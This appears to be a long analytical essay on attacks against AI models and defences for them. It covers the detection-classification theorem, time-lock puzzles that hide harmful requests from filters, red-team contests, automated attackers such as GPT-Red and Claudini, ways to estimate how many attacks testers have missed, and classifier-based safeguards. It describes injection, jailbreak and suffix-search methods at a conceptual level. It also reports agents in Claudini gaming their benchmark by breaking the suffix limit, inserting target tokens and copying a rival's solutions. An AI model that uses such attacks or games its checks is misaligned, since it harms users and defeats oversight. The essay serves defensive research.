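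The search always finds a picture, because *x* itself is within *ε*/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. Any picture it finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* away from *x*, and the detector never gives a wrong class within that distance, so the answer must be right. An error-correcting code that can detect two errors in a word can correct one for the same reason.

This classifier is useful for checking claims about detectors, even though its search would take far too long for practical use. One detector for CIFAR-10 pictures supposedly had 75% accuracy against changes with an overall size of up to 2.9. This would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Most of the designers had tested their detectors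 only against fixed attacks.

A detector can pass this check and still fail. The claims for The Odds are Odd, a defence that measures how noise changes a network's scores, implied an accuracy of at least 66% at a distance where the best classifier had 79%. Those claims were plausible, but an adaptive attack had already defeated the defence. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem better. On CIFAR-10, one classifier provably gets 39% of pictures right when each colour value may change by up to 4, and one detector provably achieves 37% when the limit is 8.

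The proof leaves open whether detection is easier for a defender with realistic computing power. Tramèr doubts that it is, because better classifiers seem to need more data rather than more computation, but this is a judgement, not part of the theorem. The proof also requires a measure of distance in which two steps of *ε*/2 never add up to more than *ε*. The usual measure for stickers that cover part of a picture lacks this property, and jailbreaks have no agreed measure. Robust detection could still be possible even where the proof applies, since people seem to classify slightly altered pictures without difficulty.

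### Filters that can do less than the model

A filter that screens a language model's prompts normally has to use much less computation than the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that an attacker could in principle exploit this difference with a time-lock puzzle, which encrypts a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a set amount of computation.

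The sender chooses two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *n*. The key to the message is the remainder when

*r*^(2^*t*)

is divided by *n*. Someone who knows only *n* has to start with *r* and square it *t* times, one step after another, or so cryptographers believe. The sender can take a short cut by replacing 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). For example, let *p* = 5, *q* = 7, *r* = 3 and *t* = 10. The slow way takes ten squarings. For the short cut, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 24, and 3¹⁶ leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 35, which is also the answer the slow way gives. When *t* is a billion, the slow way takes a billion squarings and the short cut is still quick.

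The attacker encrypts a harmful request with such a key and hides it in an innocent prompt. To do this, the attacker runs a program that generates text by choosing randomly among likely next words, but replaces the random numbers with the encrypted message. The resulting prompt reads like any other. A model given the details of the program can recover the encrypted message, do the *t* steps to decrypt it and carry out the request. A filter limited to far fewer steps can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with much more computing power fails.

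The model in this proof looks for hidden messages and obeys them, which ordinary chatbots don't do. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model may be contrived, but point out that weaknesses cryptographers once thought contrived have later led to real thefts. Their main theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. They argue that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. That argument is less convincing for a company that wants one copy of its own model to check another.

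Checking answers avoids part of the problem, because bomb-making instructions in an answer are recognisable however well the attacker hid the request. A further theorem covers harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even one with more computing power than the model. This applies only when harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan whose bad effects appear after someone carries it out. Ball and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method of filtering can guarantee safety for every possible model. This result is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe.

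### When the protector has to go first

Attackers might win because neural networks are easier to fool than to protect, rather than because attackers move second. If so, people who try to fool a network should still win when they have to move first. Two studies let us check this, because in both, people use adversarial examples to protect themselves and can't change them later.

The first concerns Fawkes and LowKey, programs that slightly alter photos of a person's face before they are posted. If a company trains a face-recognition model on the altered photos, the model should fail to recognise the person in ordinary pictures, such as those from a security camera. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested the programs on photos of 530 celebrities. When the trainer had not prepared for the programs, the model misidentified protected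 people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

The researchers then acted as the trainer. They ran other people's photos through the same public programs and trained the model to recognise a person from both altered and unaltered versions. The model's error rate for protected people fell to no more than the average for everyone.

A trainer can also just wait for better models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered pictures of objects to fool leading models from 2015. The pictures also fooled other models of that period, but hardly affected later ones. Their evidence that waiting works is weaker for faces. Version 1.0 of Fawkes, released in April 2021, failed against a model called MagFace. But MagFace had come out the month before, so this failure to transfer to a different model had little to do with time.

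Improving the protection later doesn't change the photos that a company has already copied. Version 1.0 completely fooled one model when a person used it on every photo. When half of the photos had the older version's protection instead, the model was wrong only 6% of the time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race here, because a trainer who learns to resist the old alterations can use the old photos and ignore the new ones. They tested one protected person at a time on tidy collections of photos, which may have made the trainer's task easier.

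Artists face the same difficulty with Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which alter pictures so that an image generator trained on them will copy the artist's style badly. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) weakened all three with ordinary image-processing tools, most of which existed before the protections did. They trained a generator on protected pictures by ten artists and asked people to compare its imitations with ones based on unprotected pictures. If the protection had no effect, people would prefer each kind half the time. With the best single method, people preferred the imitation of protected art more than 40% of the time for the median artist, for all three protections. For Glaze, the figure was 30% even when the researchers did not try to defeat it, probably because their training program differed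 slightly from the one its designers had tested.

A forger can also try several methods and keep the best picture. When Hönig and colleagues did this with four methods, the results were at least as good as a single imitation of unprotected art. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as they note, because it sets four tries against one. If all five pictures were equally good, the best would be among the forger's four 80% of the time. The researchers also used paid online workers as judges, because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to take part.

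Glaze's designers responded with version 2.1, which protects against these particular methods. Artists can use it for new work, but pictures they have already posted keep the old protection.

The people using adversarial examples lost in both cases, as we would expect if the order of moves matters more than the method. They also had the disadvantage of getting no feedback, since someone who posts an altered photo never finds out whether a company's private model still recognises them. A person attacking a chatbot can read its answer and try again. The two studies don't separate the effects of moving first and getting no feedback.

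### Do published attacks exaggerate the advantage?

Researchers may get more credit for breaking a defence than for building one. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) classified the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 for papers from security conferences and 1.12 for those from AI conferences.

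The overall ratio depends heavily on the choice of surveys. One on black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while another on defences with mathematical guarantees cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Across all 16 surveys, without removing duplicates, the ratio of attack to defence papers is 1.40. Leaving out only the first survey lowers it to 1.10, and leaving out only the second raises it to 1.92. Zhang also counts tools that protect people from face recognition as attacks. An excess of attack papers could be reasonable in a young field, because researchers need to know how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang accepts this for some topics but doubts it for older ones such as adversarial examples, where the threats are already well known.

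A better reason to distrust the published record is that attacks and defences face different standards of proof. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence paper has to persuade reviewers that attacks it didn't test would also fail. A researcher who fails to break a defence may have nothing to publish. If researchers attacked 20 defences, broke 10 and wrote only about those, readers would see 10 attempts, all successful. Companies also have little reason to publish the details of defences that work.

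Studies that test many defences and report every result are less open to this bias. They also found that most defences were weaker than their designers had claimed, but the gap was often smaller than in the famous failures, as in the AutoAttack tests.

Papers on attacks also tend to leave out what failed attempts cost a criminal. Suppose a company closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Each account then gives the attacker about a 2% chance, so a success takes about 50 accounts on average. If an account costs $10, that comes to $500, and the attack is profitable if a success brings in $1,000. If the company closes accounts after five blocked attempts, the average cost rises to about $2,000 and the attack loses money. The stricter rule will also shut out more honest users whose requests the filter blocks by mistake, and it won't affect an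 attacker who can practise on a downloaded copy of the model.

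## How do developers search for attacks before release, and how much do they miss?

Attackers can respond to a model only after developers release it. To find out beforehand how attackers might respond, developers can employ specialists, hold public contests, pay for reports of weaknesses, train another model to attack, or have AI agents write new attack programs.

| Method | What it searches | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
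|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red team | Whatever a few specialists think of | Their time | Unfamiliar kinds of attack, and most variations on familiar ones |
| Public contest | Set scenarios, with hundreds or thousands of people attacking | Prizes and a safe test site | Goals that aren't in the scenarios |
| Bounty | Whatever outsiders expect to be paid for | A payment for each finding | Attacks that take more work than the reward is worth |
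| Trained attacker model | Many variations of what its training rewards | Computation | Attacks outside the threat model used in training |
| Agents that write attack programs | New combinations of known algorithms | Computation, and a reliable way to score results | Attacks whose progress is hard to score |

### Paying people to attack

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that people found the first successful prompt injections by hand in Google's tests of its Gemini models. But manual testing soon became too slow. An attack that fails once can succeed the next time, so testers have to repeat each attempt, and they have to start again with every new version of the model.

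Contests bring in far more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held by the security company Gray Swan from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, a shopping assistant had information that its user was 14, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun. Other tasks involved making an agent leak private data, give out forbidden information or adopt a goal that conflicted with its rules. Gray Swan hid the models' names, added tasks every week and offered $171,800 in prizes.

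Participants in Gray Swan's competition made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them (about 3.4%) succeeded. They eventually got every model to carry out every forbidden behaviour. The prizes came to about 10 cents per attempt and $2.80 per success, not counting Gray Swan's costs of building and running the site. Instructions planted in outside material worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

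Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attack per behaviour made models break the rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and ten attacks per behaviour made most models break them on nearly all behaviours. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were the most likely to work on other models, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful task changed, worked on 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

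A second contest, in late 2025, was harder because attackers also had to make the agent hide from the user that anything had gone wrong. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers replayed a sample of the successful attacks, the 44 that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A developer with little money for testing can therefore learn a lot from attacks on the model that is hardest to attack.

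The results of a contest also depend on who enters. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one person, that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the contest might not have found its most widely useful technique.

Gray Swan relaunched its contest site in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI for a new round on prompt injection. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), chief executive Matt Fredrikson says that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. The best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, because the attacker may have to set up a scam website or plant images in a forum. Gray Swan has added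 beginners' challenges to train new people. It also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted testers sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual safeguards.

A bounty is like a contest with no closing date and no set scenarios. Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 works roughly this way, though it limits which findings count. Bounties cost little when nobody finds anything, but the developer then learns little, because bounty hunters normally report only successes, whereas a contest site also records failed attempts. If nobody claims a reward, skilled people may have tried for thousands of hours, or they may have had better-paid work elsewhere.

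### Training a model to attack

Google automated its tests with four programs that search for attacks. In a typical test, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation in which the attacker has planted text. The text is meant to make Gemini send out a private detail from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker can't see that conversation, so the text has to work in many different ones. Shi and colleagues scored each text on 500 conversations that the program had not used to develop it.

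The first program uses one model to suggest texts and another to criticise them, guided by the probability that Gemini will take the forbidden action. The second starts with a direct request, adds random tokens to the end and keeps those that raise this probability. The third uses only Gemini's output, and ranks failed attempts by how closely that output resembles the command the attacker wants. The fourth rewrites successful texts into thousands of variations, which Google used mainly as training data.

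In every setting, at least one of Google's attack programs succeeded in more than 70% of conversations with a Gemini 2.0 model that had no defences. Developing a highly successful attack text cost less than $10. The programs found attacks that people working by hand would be unlikely to find, such as effective strings of meaningless tokens, and they produced far more variety than a team could write.

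They also exposed a weakness that a static test would have missed. After Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist the attacks, the success rate of a large set of old attacks was 18%, down from 92% on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues then ran the programs from scratch on the new model, using a calendar function that the training had left out. The random-token program's success rate fell from 98.6% to zero, but the rate for the third program, which writes ordinary sentences, fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

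OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to target Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type on the user's behalf. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of the browser agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker revises the draft several times before submitting it. OpenAI's attacker has better information than outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

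OpenAI's automated attacker could lead an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas earlier automated attacks had mostly made models print a phrase or take a single wrong step. In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says the attacker also used strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, and that a new class of attack led it to update Atlas that December.

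In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a stronger attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and a defender earned one when it resisted the injection and still finished the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find better attacks. The training took as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest runs of this kind, which few other organisations could match.

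GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a copy of the late-2025 contest, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-5.1 joined the contest halfway through and people had less time to attack it than the other models. But the gap is so large that GPT-Red is almost certainly better at this task. GPT-Red also succeeded against a live AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the real machine sell an expensive item for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

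OpenAI's claims of novelty need more caution. It credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a "novel class" of attacks that imitate the model's own private reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's argument for a conclusion it has already reached. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists the same idea among the common strategies of spring 2025, and in the later contest it had the highest success rate of 27 strategies, at 4.3%. GPT-Red seems to have made a known trick far more effective. That may be as useful to a developer as finding a new one, since the weaker version had not revealed how serious the problem was.

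### Having agents write the attack program

Unlike GPT-Red, which writes injections, the AI agents in *Claudini* (2026) wrote programs that search for attacks. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 published methods, the results of those methods and a script for testing new ones. Most of the methods were derived from the suffix method of Zou and colleagues. The agent read the results, wrote a new method, ran it within a fixed computing budget, studied the outcome and started again. It could continue for 100 rounds or more without human help.

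Each method looks for a suffix *x* that makes a model produce a chosen sequence of tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on. The score to minimise is

*L*(*x*) = −Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *x*, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁),

which is low when the model is likely to produce exactly that sequence. Suppose there are two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. A suffix that raises both probabilities to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.21. The agent gets a precise number after every experiment, so it can tell a small improvement from none.

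The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safety classifier with downloadable weights. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological and similar weapons. The best existing method got 48% of these requests past the classifier. In two separate runs, the agent's best methods got 75% and 80% past it. The existing methods had fitted the practice request almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, while the performance of the agent's methods dropped much less. The 80% figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 40 requests to pick the most successful of 100 versions.

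For the second experiment, the agent developed its methods on three small models by trying to make them produce random tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so only a better search method can help. The researchers then used the finished methods against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection. The best one made the model print a chosen word in all 50 tests, while the best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. Only the method carried over from the small models, so the program still had to compute a new suffix using white-box access to the large one. Making a model print a word is also easier than making an agent send money.

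To test how much the agents depended on earlier work, the researchers reran the random-token task with only the 2023 suffix method in the library. Claude's lowest loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library, and GPT-5.5's was 6.03, compared with 1.06. The restriction was incomplete, because the agents still had internet access and Claude used it to find another published method. On the other hand, the full library included the earlier methods' scores, so the agents could see where to start. Either way, agents can make good use of published attacks, which criminals can also download.

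Most of the gains came from combining existing methods. The most successful method on random tokens merged two of the agent's earlier hybrids of published methods, and the agent then tried 46 settings for it. A conventional program that only tuned existing methods, with 100 trials on each of 25, reached a best loss about ten times higher than Claude's. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get the search moving again when it got stuck. *Claudini* treats these results as a lower bound, because a setup that let agents examine a search halfway through might produce more original ideas.

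The agents also cheated. In one run, after Claude stopped finding real improvements, it lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and searched for lucky random starting points. This improved its practice score but didn't help on new requests. GPT-5.5 found that it could put the target tokens into its own starting text, and in another run it looked at a competing agent's solutions. Developers who use such agents need test cases that the agents can't see.

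Agents did worse when they first had to get other people's software working. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* from 51 implementations of published defences for image classifiers and 24 tidied-up versions from a self-study course. The agent receives the code and must alter 1,000 images so that the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level. In March 2025, the best agent on the 51 implementations broke 21% of them, while the best on the course versions broke 75%.

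Most failures came before the attack itself. On the real code, the best agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost only about $0.51 per defence and broke 6 of the 51, which comes to roughly $4.30 for each one broken.

By July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had raised the scores to 37% on real code and 87% on the exercises by combining several agents. The best single-model score they report on real code is 30%, by Claude Opus 4. These are the latest published scores, but agents have since become much better at programming and would probably do better now. Developers testing their own models also avoid most of the difficulty, because they have working code and can give the agent a clear score.

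### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts, each with the same probability *p* of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*. So 10,000 failures make it unlikely that *p* is above 0.03%. But if *p* were 0.03%, another 10,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. If the tester initially considered every value of *p* equally likely, then after the first search fails they should think there is about a 50% chance that a second search of the same length will find something.

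Assuming that attackers will make the same kind of attempts as testers is usually a bigger problem than the number of attempts. *AgentDyn* (2026) tried several standard prompt injections on GPT-5.1, which succeeded at most 5% of the time. Attacks designed by hand for its scenarios succeeded 5.6% of the time. Its researchers suspected that attacks had fallen behind defences, and a few months later GPT-Red beat the same model in 84% of scenarios. The scenarios were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the earlier low rates were evidently due more to weak attacks than to GPT-5.1's robustness.

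Ready-made attacks now reveal even less about the strongest models. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) describes a trained attacker that spreads its request over several messages. It succeeded about 82% of the time on average against five mostly older or smaller models. GPT-6 Astra and three other hardened models resisted every attack in the study that works without training. A developer who reports that such a model passed a test of ready-made attacks has shown only that copying old attacks won't work.

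A clean result also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers looked for. For example, testers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but Amazon's researchers found a narrower bypass.

Test results are more informative if testers report how much effort it took to find an attack, or how much they spent without finding one. The nonprofit FAR.AI did this for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke known jailbreaks into their components, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all fields and $24 for cyberattacks alone, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was less than $300. FAR.AI found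 no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The ranking is useful because all four models faced the same attacks, but the dollar figures are a less reliable guide to security. They assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expert work increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI itself says the result for the two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety". A government or a well-funded criminal group could also easily afford $14,000.

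### Estimating what remains

A developer can record how many new techniques testers find per hour. If they find 40 in the first 100 hours, 20 in the next 100 and 10 in the 100 after that, and the rate keeps halving, they should eventually find about 10 more. Ozment and Schechter used the same reasoning, with a more careful model, to estimate how many old flaws remained in OpenBSD. If testers instead keep finding 20 in every 100 hours, the developer can't use the record to set an upper limit on how many are left.

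In the late-2025 contest, the number of successful attacks rose almost in a straight line for every model. Dziemian and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that even the more robust models stay vulnerable under sustained pressure. But the trend is little help in estimating how many techniques are still undiscovered, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates. Someone who reworded one good attack 60 times added 60 successes. The curves for some models bent upwards when people found a template that worked widely. To estimate how many techniques remain, a developer would have to group the attacks by technique and plot only the first success in each group.

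Once the attacks are grouped by technique, a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good can estimate the chance that the next successful attack will use a new one. The chance is about *n*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of successful attacks so far and *n*₁ is the number of techniques that appear only once among them. With 200 successes and 10 techniques seen once, this is 5%. The estimate holds only while the same sort of people keep attacking in the same way, so even one clever newcomer can invalidate it.

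Extrapolating from a few attempts can also mislead. On a Gray Swan benchmark, strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Some cases must therefore be much harder than others, and assuming independence would have exaggerated the danger. But each tenfold increase in attempts added about 29 percentage points. If that trend continued, 1,000 attempts would succeed in about 92% of cases, and a test that stopped at 100 would have missed successful attacks in about 29% of cases.

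### Why testers and attackers may search in different places

Two teams can estimate how many attack techniques they have both missed by comparing their lists. If one team finds *a* techniques, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total is about *ab*/*m*. For example, if the teams find 20 and 15 techniques, with 10 on both lists, the estimated total is 30. They have found 25 between them, so they have missed about five. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

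The formula assumes that a technique found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Teams with the same training and tools will tend to find the same techniques, so *m* will be too high and the estimate too low. AI agents may make the problem worse. In the *Claudini* experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, made by different companies, independently arrived at the same central idea for an algorithm. Two developers who ran such agents might produce nearly identical lists of techniques and wrongly conclude that few were left to find. The overlap would be reassuring only about attackers who use similar agents, since they would tend to miss the same techniques.

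Developers have advantages that outsiders lack, such as access to a model's hidden reasoning, its gradients and huge amounts of computation, but they also limit which attacks they search for. GPT-Red's threat model lets it alter only a single tool response or a few unimportant files, so its training doesn't prepare it for an attack that plants half of an instruction in an email and the other half on a web page. Participants in the late-2025 contest had only one turn, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's reply, though they could see the whole conversation beforehand, which a real attacker usually can't. Outside attackers choose their own goals and combine tools that the developer never tested together.

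The best evidence about what a method misses comes from trying another method on the same targets. Nasr and colleagues gave 29 scenarios to both people and the search program. People solved all of them, while the program missed 31%. On the contest scenarios that OpenAI copied, GPT-Red solved 84% and people solved 13%, so at least 71% of the scenarios had a working attack that people missed. Attackers trained in 2026 are much stronger than the 2025 search program, but people might still solve some of the scenarios that GPT-Red could not.

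A developer could make this comparison routine by keeping one group of testers away from the model until the others have finished. If the late group finds six techniques and the first group had already found four of them, the first search caught about two thirds of what people like the late group can find. With only six techniques, the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%, so the late group would have to find many more before the developer could rely on the figure.

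## Can defenders repair systems faster than attackers break them?

Testing before release doesn't find every attack, so developers also have to repair models that are already in use. Suppose a new attack appears *T* days after each repair, and the next repair takes *R* days. Attackers then have a working attack for

*R* / (*T* + *R*)

of the time. If *T* is 30 and *R* is 3, this exposure is 9%. If both are 3, it is 50%. Only the ratio matters, so if attackers become ten times faster and *T* falls from 30 days to 3, the developer has to cut *R* from three days to about seven hours to keep exposure at 9%.

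*R* starts when the attack first works, even if the developer doesn't know about it. Bilge and Dumitras found that attackers secretly used software flaws for 312 days on average. If *T* is 30 days and the developer takes 312 days to notice an attack and three more to stop it, exposure is 91%. This developer would gain far more from noticing attacks sooner than from stopping them in one day instead of three.

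Fast repair can also discourage attackers. An attack that costs 500 to develop and earns 50 a day is profitable only if it works for more than ten days. But fast repair won't deter someone who needs a model's help for a single afternoon.

### From one attack to a repaired model

To repair a model, a developer first needs an example of the attack, which may come from usage logs, a bounty hunter or an automated attacker. Blocking that one wording would achieve little, so the developer has a language model write many variants of it. The developer then trains a safety classifier, or the model itself, on these variants together with harmless requests. Before release, the developer checks that the new version still helps honest users and that old weaknesses haven't returned, the second of which is called regression testing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company regression-tested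 GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed relying on quick repairs instead of trying to build a model that resists every jailbreak. The researchers gave the defender one successful example of each of six known jailbreak techniques. A language model summarised how each example worked and made 1,000 attempts at writing similar prompts for other harmful requests. Of five ways to use these prompts, retraining the classifier that screens the model's inputs worked best.

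After this repair, the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques fell by 99.6%, or about 250-fold. Peng and colleagues also tried modified techniques that the defender had not seen, such as putting a request in Morse code instead of a simpler cipher. The success rate of those attacks fell by 93.6%, or about 16-fold. Attacks of both kinds succeeded 1.3% of the time on average when the classifier trained on the full set of generated variants, but 12% of the time when it trained only on repeated copies of the original examples.

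The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests. The increase may be larger for requests from other sources, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations.

The experiment measured the number of examples a repair needs but not the time it takes. It also assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer after the model had given it. The evaluation was static, meaning that the modified attacks were fixed in advance and nobody searched for new ones that would get past the repaired classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works may be able to exploit it. They also warn against relying on rapid repair alone where a single answer could do great harm, because the repair begins only after an attack has succeeded.

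### Classifiers trained from written rules

A developer can also train a classifier before seeing any attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts with a written list of rules called a constitution. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and programs translate and paraphrase them and add known jailbreaks. One classifier trained on these data screens requests. Another checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it midway. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the rules and generates new data.

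Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One participant appeared to succeed because of a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Developers therefore need to test the whole system, including the software that acts on the classifier's decision.

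The prototype also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which refused 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic than the model alone and needed 23.7% more computing. This version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, which was stricter than this version.

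*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that later got past classifiers of this design. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and had the model reassemble them. Others made the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. These attacks also make the model less capable. Two that combined splitting and disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult multiple-choice science test from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other, where guessing would score about 25%.

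Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. To save compute, it then added a smaller classifier that passes only suspicious conversations to the larger one. In the final version, the smaller classifier is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of values from vectors that the protected model already computes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

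The table counts an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost, compared with the older design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
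| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers found about a quarter as many high-risk attacks per attempt on the final system as on the older design. But the numbers are small. If the two systems were equally robust, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of 14 attacks was on the final system. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on that system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme didn't find one for the two classifiers in sequence either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

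The reduction in cost is much clearer. If the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the final system would add less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast its 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of that improvement.

A repair can also make a safeguard less strict. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from experts, generating new data, retraining the classifier and checking that it still blocked dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model after the update. The update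 came out on 7 August, about two months after the model. Anthropic had taken only weeks to fix the bypass that Amazon reported, but that repair blocked more harmless requests. A developer in a hurry can block too much at first and then take longer to work out what to allow.

### An agent that writes its own rules

Retraining takes time, so some researchers have tried to let an agent learn from attacks without it. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviews the full record of each task after the agent finishes. If the model flags something the agent did as harmful, the system writes a rule about what to look for and how to respond next time. It groups similar rules under more general ones. Before each new task, it adds to the agent's instructions up to three rules that seem relevant, along with the general rules above them. The repair time *R* can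 then be as short as the time between two tasks.

Le and colleagues tested the method with two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which revise their prompts after seeing the agent's responses. They compared it with four defences that don't learn during the test. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Attacker | No defence | Best static defence | Self-Evolving Defense |
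|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
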